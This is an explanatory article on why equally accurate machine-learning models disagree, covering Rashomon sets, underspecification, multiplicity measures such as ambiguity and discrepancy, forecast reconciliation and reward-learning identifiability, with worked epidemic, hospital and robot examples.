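# When equally good AI models disagree: telling harmful underspecification from harmless indifference

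## How equally good models come to disagree

In machine learning, a model is a rule that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat". Engineers generally produce the rule by running a training procedure, which adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit a collection of examples. Many different settings of those numbers usually fit the examples about equally well, but the resulting models can behave differently on inputs unlike the examples. Some of these differences mean that a model has learned the wrong rule and will cause harm in use. Others are harmless, as when two translation systems choose different synonyms and the reader does not care which. The usual check on a model does not distinguish the harmful differences from the harmless ones.

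### Training, testing and chance

That check is the held-out test, in which engineers set aside a random part of the examples before training and measure the model's error on that part afterward. Because the split is random, a low error is good evidence of how the model will perform on further inputs from the same source, but weak evidence of how it will perform on anything else. A model that detects eye disease may do well on held-out pictures from the four types of camera in its training data and badly on pictures from a fifth type. Researchers call a difference between the mix of inputs in training and the mix in use a distribution shift. Inputs of a kind that was absent or very rare in training are called off-distribution.

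Chance also affects training. The numbers inside a neural network, the type of model behind most current AI, start at random values, and the training program shuffles the examples. Both depend on a random seed, an arbitrary number that starts the computer's random number generator. Nobody picks a seed for its effect on the finished model, but training again with the same data and code and a different seed produces a different model.

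### The Rashomon set

Many models can share the top score. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people give conflicting accounts of one crime. An analyst who wants to predict something from the best five of thirty variables has about 140,000 ways to pick the five. Usually, many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest, but the variables that appear important differ from one equation to the next. Breiman also trained one small neural network 100 times, each time from new starting values, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

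Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, gave the idea an exact boundary. They begin with a class of models F, a loss L that scores each prediction (lower is better), and a reference model f_ref, which might be the flowchart that an emergency room already uses to judge how badly a patient is hurt. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above the reference model's:

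R(ε) = { f in F : E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(f_ref)] + ε }

Here E is the average over the whole population of cases. In practice analysts have to average over a sample, and many use the best model they can find as the reference. Models are equally good in this sense when they belong to the same set.

Researchers have to choose the tolerance ε, and if they make it too wide, the set includes plainly worse models, whose disagreements are unsurprising. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks and tried ten tolerances, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, at least two networks in the set gave different answers for up to about half of the test pictures. A picture counts even if only one network dissents, so two networks picked at random may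 disagree less often. Larger sets did not necessarily produce more disagreement. On tables of measurements, changing only the networks' starting values tended to give the smallest sets and the most disputed cases.

Developers can compare models on more than accuracy. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) counts models as members of the same set when they perform similarly on every measure the developers apply, so each added measure can shrink the set. *Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) attributes the large size of these sets partly to small and noisy samples and partly to unrecorded facts. Much of the rest comes from how people train models, including where training starts and when it stops.

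### Underspecification

A Rashomon set is a collection of models, whereas underspecification is a condition of the procedure that produces them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with similar held-out error. This is a problem when those models differ in ways that the held-out test does not measure, because nothing in the procedure then favours the model that its users need. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a later summary by D'Amour and Heller (2021), describes the problem as a gap between the requirements that people have in mind and those that training enforces.

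To test how much the seed matters, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed. On held-out pictures from ImageNet, a large photo collection, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. The team then ran stress tests, including some on the same pictures with heavy artificial damage. On coarsely pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times the spread on clean pictures. Altered brightness had a much smaller effect, with average accuracy of 60.7% and a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A copy's score on clean pictures barely predicted its rank on damaged ones, which suggests that the poor performers were not just slightly worse networks let in by a loose standard for "equally good".

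Even on clean pictures, two copies gave different labels to 16% of the ImageNet test set on average. They disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings, compared with about 25% of ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. When equally good models give different predictions for the same case, researchers call it predictive multiplicity. More data and a bigger network reduced the disagreement but did not remove it. A larger classifier, first trained on a separate collection of some 300 million images, reached 86.2% accuracy on clean pictures with a spread of 0.09 points between copies, but the spread was still 1.9 points on low-contrast pictures.

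Variation of this size also makes methods harder to compare. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) shows through simulations that, in medical imaging, differences between seeds increase the evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another.

For language models, which predict the next word or piece of a word in a text, the evidence is more mixed. *PolyPythias* (2025) assembled ten training runs at each of five model sizes and found training largely stable, with some exceptions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much the predicted probabilities differed among five of those runs at each size. Between steps 256 and 2,000, early in training, the runs' predictions grew further apart even as every run got better at predicting text. The larger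 models' predictions later became more similar again, but those of the smallest models never did. Disagreement stayed greatest on rare words, and was greater on nouns and verbs than on words like "the" and "of". The largest of these models had 410 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. If the trend with size continues, bigger models should disagree less on ordinary text, but this assumption is least safe for rare cases.

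### A worked example: forecasting an epidemic

D'Amour and colleagues also use an example with only two unknown numbers, simple enough to follow by hand. Epidemiologists often forecast an outbreak with the SIR model, which sorts a population into people who are susceptible, infectious or recovered. The transmission rate β is the number of people whom one infectious person infects per day while nearly everybody is still susceptible. D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. With S and I as the susceptible and infectious shares of the population, the model reads:

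dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − I/D

At the start of an outbreak, S is close to 1, so the infectious share grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts show this difference but almost nothing more about β or D, because every pair of values with the same difference fits the counts equally well.

Take a long illness with β = 0.2 and D = 10 days, and a short one with β = 0.6 and D = 2 days. Both grow at 0.1 a day. They differ in the basic reproduction number R₀ = βD, the number of people whom one case infects, on average, in a wholly susceptible population. It is 2 for the long illness and 1.2 for the short one, and it governs how high the epidemic climbs. The infectious share peaks when dI/dt = 0, that is, when S has fallen to 1/R₀. Dividing dI/dt by dS/dt gives dI/dS = −1 + 1/(R₀S). Integrating from the start of the outbreak, with S near 1 and I near 0, gives I = 1 − S + (ln S)/R₀.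 Putting in S = 1/R₀ yields the peak:

peak infectious share = 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀

| | Long illness | Short illness |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β, per day | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Days infectious, D | 10 | 2 |
| Early growth, β − 1/D, per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| R₀ = βD | 2 | 1.2 |
| Infectious at the peak | 15% | 1.5% |
| New infections per day at that moment | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Ever infected | 80% | 31% |
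| R₀ if β falls by 30% | 1.4 | 0.84 |

The choice between the models hardly matters for next week's forecast. Seven days of growth at 0.1 a day roughly doubles the number of infectious people in both models, so a laboratory deciding how many test kits to order can use either one.

A health ministry planning hospital beds is in a different position, because the peaks differ by a factor of ten. The factor for beds is probably smaller, since demand for beds depends more on the flow of new infections than on the number of current ones, as Keeling and Dyson (2024) point out in *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak...* (their more general formula reduces to the one above when everybody starts out susceptible). On that measure, the long illness is about twice as bad at its peak, so a ministry that prepared for the wrong illness would still have half the beds it needed, or twice as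 many. It could also choose the wrong countermeasures. A 30% cut in transmission brings R₀ below 1 for the short illness, and the outbreak dies away, but under the long illness it keeps growing. Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, make the general point that outbreaks with the same early curve but different parameters can respond quite differently to an intervention.

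The model the ministry gets depends on where the fitting starts. In the simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, a computer fitted β and D to early case counts by gradient descent, a method that starts from a guess and improves it in small steps. Different starting values for D led to models that fit the early counts equally well but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The data came from the SIR model itself, so a wrong theory of epidemics could not have caused the disagreement.

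Counting cases more often would not have helped much. Case and colleagues increased the number of observations before the peak from 10 to 40 and learned little more about β. *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (Melikechi, Young and colleagues, 2021) explains in theory why inference so long before the peak is unreliable. Information from outside the case counts does help. Studies of how long patients carry the virus narrow down D, and surveys of how many people each person meets per day narrow down β.

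Real outbreaks pose the same problem. *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (2014) shows that a growth rate of 1/28 a day fits an R₀ of 1.5 with an infectious period of 14 days, 2.0 with 28 days, or 2.5 with 42 days. Keeling and Dyson recount that when the Omicron variant of the coronavirus reached England in late 2021, early data showed clearly how much faster it was growing than its predecessor, Delta, but not how severe it was or how much time passed between successive infections. December projections from one University of Warwick model ranged from a peak of 1,500 hospital admissions a day to 25,000. Part of that range reflects different assumptions about government restrictions rather than uncertainty about the virus.

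### Failures that vary and failures that every model shares

Bad behaviour after a distribution shift can also come from what D'Amour and colleagues call structural failure, in which the training data make the wrong feature useful. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous, and they may have known things about the patient that the photograph did not show. The ink therefore carried real information, and a model had to use it to reach the lowest possible held-out error. In a clinic where the classifier is used before any doctor has marked the lesion, the ink is missing, and all the models that did best on the test fail. Retraining with another seed will not help, so engineers have to change the data or the training objective, for instance by collecting examples from several settings in which the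 misleading feature does not always accompany the disease. With underspecification, a suitable model may already be among the equally good ones, and choosing it need not reduce accuracy.

Retraining with new seeds can roughly distinguish these failures, since underspecification makes the copies' results vary and structural failure makes them all worse. Results often show both. Pixelation lowered the average accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies by 56 points, while individual copies were typically only two or three points from their average, so most of the loss was common to all fifty. That common loss may not be structural, because copies that share their data, design and training recipe cover only a small part of the Rashomon set, and all of them may have a weakness that some other equally accurate network lacks. D'Amour and colleagues therefore treat variation between seeds as a conservative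 sign. Variation on a property that matters is evidence of underspecification, but its absence proves little.

The fact that models disagree doesn't show whether the disagreement does any harm. In the measure that Fehlauer and colleagues use, a difference between "begin" and "start" counts the same as a difference between two doses of a drug. The epidemic models are as far apart for the laboratory ordering test kits as for the ministry, but the disagreement is a problem only for the ministry. Ganesh and colleagues, who reviewed 80 papers on the subject, hold that a Rashomon set matters only where picking another model from it would change a real-world outcome. That rules out many disagreements, but many outcomes can also change without anyone minding. Whether a change counts as an error depends on the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the model acts, and a held-out score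 carries no information about the principal's wishes beyond what the examples already contain.

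## How disagreement is measured, and which part of it data can settle

The simplest way to measure disagreement between equally good models is to run them all on the same cases and count the conflicts. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, introduced two such counts for models that answer yes or no, and much later work builds on them. Both compare a reference model, usually the one an organisation plans to use, with the other members of its Rashomon set R(ε):

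ambiguity = the share of cases x for which at least one f in R(ε) has f(x) ≠ f_ref(x)

discrepancy = the maximum, over all f in R(ε), of the share of cases x for which f(x) ≠ f_ref(x)

Ambiguity is the share of people whose answer depends on which model is used. Discrepancy is the largest share whose answers could change if the organisation replaced its model with one other model.

Suppose a hospital uses a model that recommends either treating a patient now or waiting. Three alternatives, A, B and C, scored just as well on a thousand past patients. Ten new patients arrive, and each alternative departs from the reference model on one of them:

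| | Reference | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 2 | treat | **wait** | treat | treat |
| Patient 5 | wait | wait | **treat** | wait |
| Patient 9 | treat | treat | treat | **wait** |
| The other seven | no conflict | no conflict | no conflict | no conflict |

Three of the ten patients have a disputed recommendation, so ambiguity is 30%. No single alternative changes more than one recommendation, so discrepancy is 10%. Discrepancy also depends on the choice of reference. A and B differ from each other on two patients. Comparing every pair of models, as Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026) do in *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, therefore raises discrepancy to 20% and leaves ambiguity at 30%.

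A model's error rate limits discrepancy. When two yes-or-no models conflict on a case that has one correct answer, exactly one of them is wrong, so the number of conflicts cannot exceed their total number of errors. An alternative's error is at most ε above the reference model's, so discrepancy is at most twice the reference model's error plus ε. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) give the example of two models that are 90% and 91% accurate. The models differ on 1% of cases if the better one makes only mistakes that the other also makes, and on 19% if they never make the same mistake.

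Ambiguity can go well beyond this limit, because each model in the set can make its mistakes on different points. In a small example by Marx and colleagues, four classifiers each get 25 of 100 points wrong, and no linear classifier does better. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, but for each of the 100 points, at least two of the four disagree. With a tolerance of zero, discrepancy is therefore 50% and ambiguity is 100%.

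### Measuring disagreement on a single case

Most classifiers produce a probability, which a cut-off turns into a yes or a no. The cut-off can exaggerate disagreement, as Hsu and Calmon (2022) point out in *Rashomon Capacity*, because scores of 0.49 and 0.51 count as a conflict when it is set at 0.5. It can also hide disagreement. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, show two models of nearly equal quality that give the same yes-or-no answer for every case, although one puts a particular case's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40%. They therefore count a conflict when a model's forecast differs from the reference model's by at least δ, an amount the user has to choose. They also record each case's viable prediction range, from the lowest to the highest probability that any model in the set assigns to it.

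Hsu and Calmon's own measure, Rashomon capacity, condenses all the scores for one case x into a single number:

capacity(x) = 2^C, where C = max over w of min over q of Σ w(f) · D(f(x) ‖ q)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one set of probabilities lies from another. To calculate C, one gives each model f a weight w(f), finds the compromise forecast q with the smallest weighted average divergence from the models, and then chooses the weights that make this smallest average as large as possible. Capacity is 1 if every model gives the same scores. It equals the number of possible answers if, for each answer, some model is certain of it. For two models with scores of 0.49 and 0.51, capacity is 1.0002. It rises to 1.44 for scores of 0.1 and 0.9, and to 2 for scores of 0 and 1.

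Self-consistency is easier to explain to a patient. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) uses the term to mean the chance that two models trained on different samples of data give the same person the same answer. Researchers rarely have many separate datasets, so they use the bootstrap, which creates new training sets by drawing examples at random from the original set, allowing repeats. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) derives the measure from variance, the part of a model's error that comes from training on one dataset rather than another.

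Suppose the hospital trains 100 models this way, and one of them gives a different recommendation from the rest for a certain patient. Of the 4,950 possible pairs of models, 99 disagree, so the patient's self-consistency is 98%. For a patient who splits the models evenly, it is just under 50%. If all 100 models belong to the same Rashomon set, ambiguity counts both patients equally, although the recommendation is nearly settled for the first and close to a coin toss for the second.

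### How the search changes the result

Calculating ambiguity exactly requires searching the whole Rashomon set, which is impossible for most kinds of model. Marx and colleagues used linear classifiers, for which it is possible. A linear classifier adds up points for a person's characteristics and predicts yes if the total is above a certain threshold. One of their datasets, COMPAS, contained 5,380 American criminal justice records, which they used to predict whether someone would be arrested again. The best linear classifier was wrong about a third of the time.

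For each person, an optimisation program searched for the most accurate linear classifier that contradicted the best classifier's answer for that person. If its error was within one percentage point of the best classifier's, the person counted as disputed. Ambiguity, the share of people who were disputed, was 44%. A separate search looked within the same margin for the classifier that conflicted most often with the best one. The two disagreed on 17% of people, a figure called the discrepancy. Across eight such datasets, ambiguity at the same margin ranged from 4% to 53%.

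The team then repeated the measurement as an ordinary analyst might, fitting 1,100 classifiers with standard software and varying only the penalties that keep the points small. They found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. This search missed more than three quarters of the disputed people, although the problem and the data were the same. Another model can add a disputed case but never remove one, so a partial search gives a lower bound. In the hospital, engineers who had trained only A and B would have reported 20%. Marx and colleagues conclude that partial searches can detect multiplicity but should not be used to certify its absence.

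A wider tolerance can likewise only raise ambiguity. Marx and colleagues suggest basing the tolerance on the uncertainty in the error estimates, so that the set probably includes whichever model performs best in use. They also calculate both measures for every tolerance, so readers can see whether a small change in ε would change the results.

Researchers can only sample the set of equally good neural networks, and the disagreement they measure depends on how they draw the sample. In experiments by Apicella and colleagues, networks that differed only in the order of their training examples, or only in the random pattern of dropout (a technique that switches off parts of the network during training), often agreed more than networks that differed in their starting values. A team that only reshuffles its data may therefore report less disagreement than it would have found by varying the starting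 values.

Retraining also takes a lot of computation. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) uses dropout to generate variants of a trained network instead of training new ones, and reports speedups of roughly 20 to 5,000 times over other methods. But the variants all come from one network, so they may miss good models that work quite differently.

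Exact search has made more progress with decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple questions. A program called TreeFARMS lists every small tree within the tolerance. But the length of the list is a poor guide to disagreement, because *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) found that many trees in such sets follow identical logic and differ only in how the questions are asked. The list may also be incomplete, because earlier programs first had to turn measurements such as age into a few yes-or-no questions. *ArborEnum* (2026) works with the original measurements and shows that coarse questions can miss both good trees and disputed predictions. When exact search is too slow, ArborEnum's approximate versions recover nearly all the trees, with a median speedup of 270 times.

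Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, still recommend plain retraining for everyday use because it works with any kind of model. Retraining seems a reasonable way to find people whose cases are in dispute, but it doesn't show that everyone else's case is settled.

### When outcomes can decide who is right

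None of these measures shows which model is right, but if the models forecast events, people can compare the forecasts with what happens. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) proves that if two models disagree substantially on many cases, the outcomes in a group of those cases show how to correct at least one of the models.

For the proof, let f₁ and f₂ be models that forecast the probability of some event, and let G be a group that makes up a share μ of all cases. Suppose f₂'s forecast is at least ε higher than f₁'s for every case in G. (Here ε is a gap between forecasts, not the tolerance of a Rashomon set.) Let p₁ and p₂ be the models' average forecasts in G, and let r be the rate at which the event occurs there.

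1. Every gap is at least ε and runs in the same direction, so p₂ − p₁ ≥ ε.
2. Wherever r lies, its distances from p₁ and p₂ add up to at least ε. At least one of the averages therefore misses r by ε/2 or more.
3. Take a model f with such a miss, let p be its average forecast, and let Δ = r − p. Correct the model by adding Δ to each of its forecasts in G. For a case with outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the squared error falls by (f − y)² − (f + Δ − y)² = 2Δ(y − f) − Δ².
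4. The average of y − f over the group is Δ, so the average fall is 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ². Only a share μ of all cases has changed, so the model's overall squared error falls by μΔ², which is at least μ·ε²/4.

Suppose two models forecast complications after surgery. They agree about most patients, but for one group, 10% of the total, one model gives everyone a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.5. The true rate in the group is 0.42. The forecasts differ by ε = 0.2, so the proof shows that at least one model is off by 0.1 or more and that correcting it will lower its squared error by at least 0.1 × 0.2²/4 = 0.001.

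| | Forecast of 0.3 | Forecast of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected complications per 100 patients in the group | 30 | 50 |
| True number per 100 | 42 | 42 |
| Miss, Δ | +0.12 | −0.08 |
| Fall in overall squared error once corrected, μΔ² | 0.00144 | 0.00064 |

The model that forecasts 0.3 is the one the proof guarantees to exist. The other model misses by less than 0.1, but the same outcomes can be used to correct it too, and both models then forecast 0.42. Before the correction, their overall squared errors differed by only 0.0008, so they could easily have belonged to the same Rashomon set.

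In practice the hospital does not know the true rate and has to estimate it from patients. With 100 patients from the group, the observed rate is typically within about 5 percentage points of the true one, which is usually enough to reject 0.3 but often not 0.5. With 400 patients, the typical error halves, and the hospital can usually reject both.

The gaps have to run in the same direction because opposite gaps can cancel out. If one model is higher by 0.2 for half the group and lower by 0.2 for the rest, the two averages may be identical, and the group's overall rate cannot show which model is closer to the truth. Roth and colleagues therefore split the disputed cases by which model is higher and use whichever part gives the larger correction. If the disputed cases make up a share α of the population, one part must contain at least half of them, and the guaranteed improvement becomes α·ε²/8.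 They repeat the procedure until the models nearly agree almost everywhere. The rounds must end because each one lowers the squared error of one model, and squared error cannot fall below zero. The procedure needs outcomes that neither model trained on, and the number required depends on how much agreement people want, not on how complicated the models are.

Roth and colleagues explain that this is consistent with the 44% ambiguity Marx and colleagues measured, because the corrected model can take any form. A linear classifier with a special adjustment for one group is usually no longer linear. Analysts who insist on linear classifiers, or on networks of one design, can therefore be left with many equally good models that conflict, even though a better model exists outside that class.

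The proof also guarantees agreement rather than truth. Roth and colleagues imagine a place where it rains on half of all days. Each day may have an even chance of rain, or the rainy days may have been picked at random in advance. Nobody can tell which from past records, so two forecasters who both say 50% every day have no disagreement to resolve, even if the rainy days were already fixed.

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, turned the idea into a practical method. Their program repeatedly picks the two models that disagree most, uses held-out labelled cases to find which does worse where they differ, and adjusts that one. It then applies the same adjustment to new cases on which the two differ in the same direction. Ambiguity and discrepancy often fell close to zero, while accuracy stayed competitive. Part of that fall follows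 from the method's design, because the adjustment moves a model toward the average of all the models as well as toward the observed answers. The method does not correct errors that the models share, so the team added a separate step that compares each model with the correct answers for similar cases.

### Where the outcomes run out

Reconciliation depends on r, the observed rate in the disputed group, which is unknown for many groups. If the models disagree about a kind of case that never occurs in the available data, its share μ of that data is zero, and so is the guaranteed improvement μ·ε²/4, however far apart the forecasts are. For example, two eye-disease models may give opposite readings of pictures from a new type of camera, but pictures from the old cameras cannot show which model is right. Rare cases are a milder form of the problem. If a group makes up one case in 10,000, a hospital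 has to follow about a million patients to see 100 outcomes from it.

Sometimes the outcome that would settle a disagreement arrives too late to help with the decision. The two epidemic models in the earlier example fit the same early counts, and the height of the peak would show which is more accurate, but the health ministry has to provide the beds before then. In other cases nobody sees the outcome because of the decision itself. A lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. People can sometimes get the missing data in time, for instance by collecting labelled pictures from the new camera before the clinic relies on it.

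### Why a count cannot separate harm from indifference

Later outcomes cannot settle every disagreement. Whether a patient has a complication is a fact, but nothing that happens later will show that a translator should have written "begin" instead of "start". The amount of disagreement also cannot indicate whether it does harm, as the hospital's table shows.

The same pattern of entries in that table can represent disagreements with very different consequences. Suppose four equally good translation models each translate ten sentences. The reference model writes "start" every time, and A, B and C each write "begin" in one sentence, a different one for each model. Now suppose four models each recommend a drug dose for ten patients. The reference model recommends 5 mg every time, and A, B and C each recommend 50 mg for one patient, again a different one for each model. Ambiguity is 30% and discrepancy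 10% in both cases. Rashomon capacity is also the same if the models' probabilities match, and self-consistency is the same if the pattern holds across resampled training sets. All these measures are calculated from a table with a row for each case and a column for each model, so the same pattern of entries must give the same result. But a reader of the translations may not care which word appears, while one of the doses could kill a patient. No calculation on the table alone, however sophisticated, can distinguish the two situations.

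Measuring how far apart the answers are, and not just whether they differ, helps only if somebody supplies a suitable distance. Spelling would be a poor choice, because "5 mg" and "50 mg" are one character apart despite the tenfold difference in dose, while "begin" and "start" mean the same thing but have no letter in common. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun leave the threshold δ to the user because a gap that matters in medicine may not matter elsewhere.

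Albini and colleagues found the same difficulty in forecasts of quantities over time. Suppose one model forecasts sales of 10 today and 12 tomorrow, and another forecasts 12 and then 10. They differ by 2 on each day, as they would if the second model had forecast 12 and then 14. But only in the first case do they disagree about whether sales will rise or fall. Across 19 types of neural forecasting model and 11 datasets, how much the forecasts differed over their whole course was largely unrelated to how much they differed at each point in time. The team offers several distances, such as for direction, timing and shape, and its general definition leaves the choice open because no single distance covers everything. A shop deciding whether to restock would choose direction. That distance can then help to identify harmful disagreement, but only because the shop chose it to suit its own needs.

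Models can also make harmful errors when the count of disagreements is zero. The skin cancer classifiers that relied on surgical ink could all agree about an unmarked lesion and all be wrong. The count therefore doesn't measure harm, since a high count can also come from differences that nobody minds.

The best defence of counting disagreements is that it shows people where to look. An overseer cannot check every output, and cases on which good models conflict are a sensible place to start. Some evidence supports this. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) tested a system that sends doubtful cases to a human expert, based on how clearly a group of models favours one answer and how much each model's output changes when the input changes slightly. Compared with checking a single model, using a group let far fewer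 wrong predictions through and only moderately increased the number of cases sent for review. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues found that the cases on which near-equal models conflict often include most of those whose predictions flip when engineers later update the model. Comparing models also requires no correct answers, so it can be used on unlabelled data.

Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun note that ambiguity is the share of cases an organisation would have to set aside if it refused to act on any disputed prediction. For the rearrest data, that would be 44% of people, far too many for most offices to review carefully one by one. Roth and colleagues suggest reconciling the models first, so that experts have only a small share of cases left to examine.

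The reply is correct but incomplete, because the experts still need to know what matters to the principal. A review queue sorted by self-consistency puts the most disputed cases first. A sentence that splits 100 models evenly between "begin" and "start" would therefore rank near the top, while a patient for whom 99 models recommend 5 mg and one recommends 50 mg would rank near the bottom. If the hospital uses the one dissenting model, that patient gets the wrong dose before the reviewers reach the case.

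## When the intended use makes a difference between models harmless

A difference between two models is harmless if it cannot change the result of anything people use them for, as with the two epidemic models when a laboratory uses them to order test kits. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into an exact criterion for reward learning, in which a program tries to infer what a person wants from evidence such as demonstrations of a task.

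The program learns a reward function, which assigns points to each step an agent might take. A step consists of the agent's current situation, or state, its action and the next state. The agent then looks for an optimal policy, a way of choosing actions that earns the most points on average. Points earned t steps later usually count for less because they are multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1.

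Even unlimited evidence often fits many reward functions. Someone who always takes the stairs at work may enjoy the exercise or fear lifts, and years of watching that person in the same building will not show which. The answer doesn't affect a prediction of what the person will do tomorrow, but it would matter if the building installed an escalator.

### The criterion

Skalse and colleagues treat the evidence as a function f, where f(R) is all the evidence a person with reward function R would produce. The invariance partition of f sorts all possible reward functions into groups that would produce the same evidence. A learner with unlimited data can find the right group but cannot tell which member of it is the true reward. The group is in effect a Rashomon set with a tolerance of zero.

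The intended use is a second function, g, where g(R) is the result that people want from the reward, such as an optimal policy. It sorts the same reward functions by their results. The use tolerates the ambiguity in the evidence if every group of f fits inside a single group of g:

f ≤ g if, for all R₁ and R₂, f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

In other words, the use never depends on a distinction that we cannot draw from the evidence. The ambiguity tolerance of a use is the range of differences between learned models that leaves its result unchanged. For the person on the stairs, f is the person's choices in the building as it is now. The two explanations pass the test if g is the person's choice tomorrow in the unchanged building, but fail if g is the choice after the escalator is installed.

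Anything a program computes from the evidence alone is at least as ambiguous as the evidence. Engineers therefore cannot remove the ambiguity by processing the same data more cleverly or by training a second model on the first one's output. They need new evidence, extra assumptions or a use that tolerates more ambiguity. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) follows the same approach for people with several goals, first working out which rewards lead to the same comparisons and then which guarantees still hold.

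### A harmless difference

Potential shaping, a technique from 1999, shows how two reward functions can differ at almost every step and still recommend the same behaviour. An engineer picks any function Φ that gives each state a number, and changes the reward as follows:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. If Φ is higher near a charging dock, for instance, a robot gains points for approaching the dock and loses them for moving away. Over a journey through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra points add up to:

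[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every term except the first cancels. The total changes by an amount that depends only on where the robot starts, so the best route from there stays the best. This holds in any environment, because the sum doesn't include the chances of moving from one state to another.

The same difference can give the wrong answer if the engineer uses the learned reward to decide which of two starting places is worth more, because each place's value is off by its own Φ. The cancellation also requires the same discount rate throughout. With a different rate γ′, every later state leaves a term proportional to γ − γ′, and the best route can change. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the guarantee then fails in every environment where actions affect what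 happens next, however close the two rates are.

### When the environment changes

As long as the environment stays the same, most kinds of evidence that Skalse and colleagues examined are enough to find an optimal policy. A change in the environment can remove that guarantee completely.

Suppose a delivery robot can cut through a garden (action a) or take the road (action b). The garden route ends at the gate (state s₁) or in the flower bed (state s₂) with equal chance. The road always earns 0.5 points. Two reward functions fit everything that the robot has seen its owner do:

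| | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Points at the gate, s₁ | 1 | 10 |
| Points in the flower bed, s₂ | 1 | −8 |
| Average for the garden, s₂ 50% likely | 1 | 1 |
| Best action | garden | garden |
| Average for the garden, s₂ 90% likely | 1 | −6.2 |
| Best action | garden | road |

The owner doesn't care about the flowers under the first reward but cares a lot under the second. If the owner chooses routes by their average points, both rewards lead to the same choices. They even lead to the same mistakes if the owner errs more often when the averages are close, a pattern researchers call Boltzmann rationality.

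Then building work narrows the path, and the chance of ending up in the flower bed rises to 90%. A robot that learned the first reward still cuts through the garden. If the second reward is the true one, the robot scores −6.2 points a trip instead of the 0.5 it would get on the road. The difference of 6.7 points is its regret, the value lost by acting on one model when another is right.

The numbers could have been far worse. Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues covers every action whose chances of leading to each next state have changed. For any such action, and for any number L, some reward function fits the old evidence perfectly and gives the action an average of L in the new environment. In the garden, let x be the points at the gate and y the points in the flower bed. The reward must satisfy two equations:

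0.5x + 0.5y = 1 (it fits the old evidence)

0.1x + 0.9y = L (it averages L in the new environment)

The solution is y = (L − 0.2)/0.8 and x = 2 − y. Setting L to −6.2 gives the second reward in the table, and setting it to 100 gives 124.75 points in the flower bed and −122.75 at the gate. A solution always exists because two different lists of probabilities that each sum to 1 cannot be multiples of each other. The old evidence therefore places no limit on what the garden route is now worth.

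Skalse and Abate define a family of distances between reward functions that limit regret relative to how much is at stake, so a small distance guarantees a small loss. They show that after any change in the environment's dynamics, however slight, two rewards that fitted the old evidence equally well can be as far apart as these distances allow.

This result depends on allowing payoffs to be as extreme as necessary. If the flower bed's probability rises only from 50% to 51%, the road becomes the better choice only if the gate is worth more than 26 points and the flower bed less than −24. Somebody who knows that no outcome is worth more than 10 points or less than −10 can rule that out, since the garden route then still averages at least 0.82. The theorem shows that behaviour alone cannot guarantee a safe transfer to a new environment, but knowing something about the stakes can be enough to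 show that a small change is safe.

### Evidence that separates the rewards

Theorem 4.2 applies to evidence that depends only on averages over what might happen next, such as the owner's choice of route. The robot's makers could instead ask the owner to compare the outcomes directly. The owner has no preference between the gate and the flower bed under the first reward, but strongly prefers the gate under the second.

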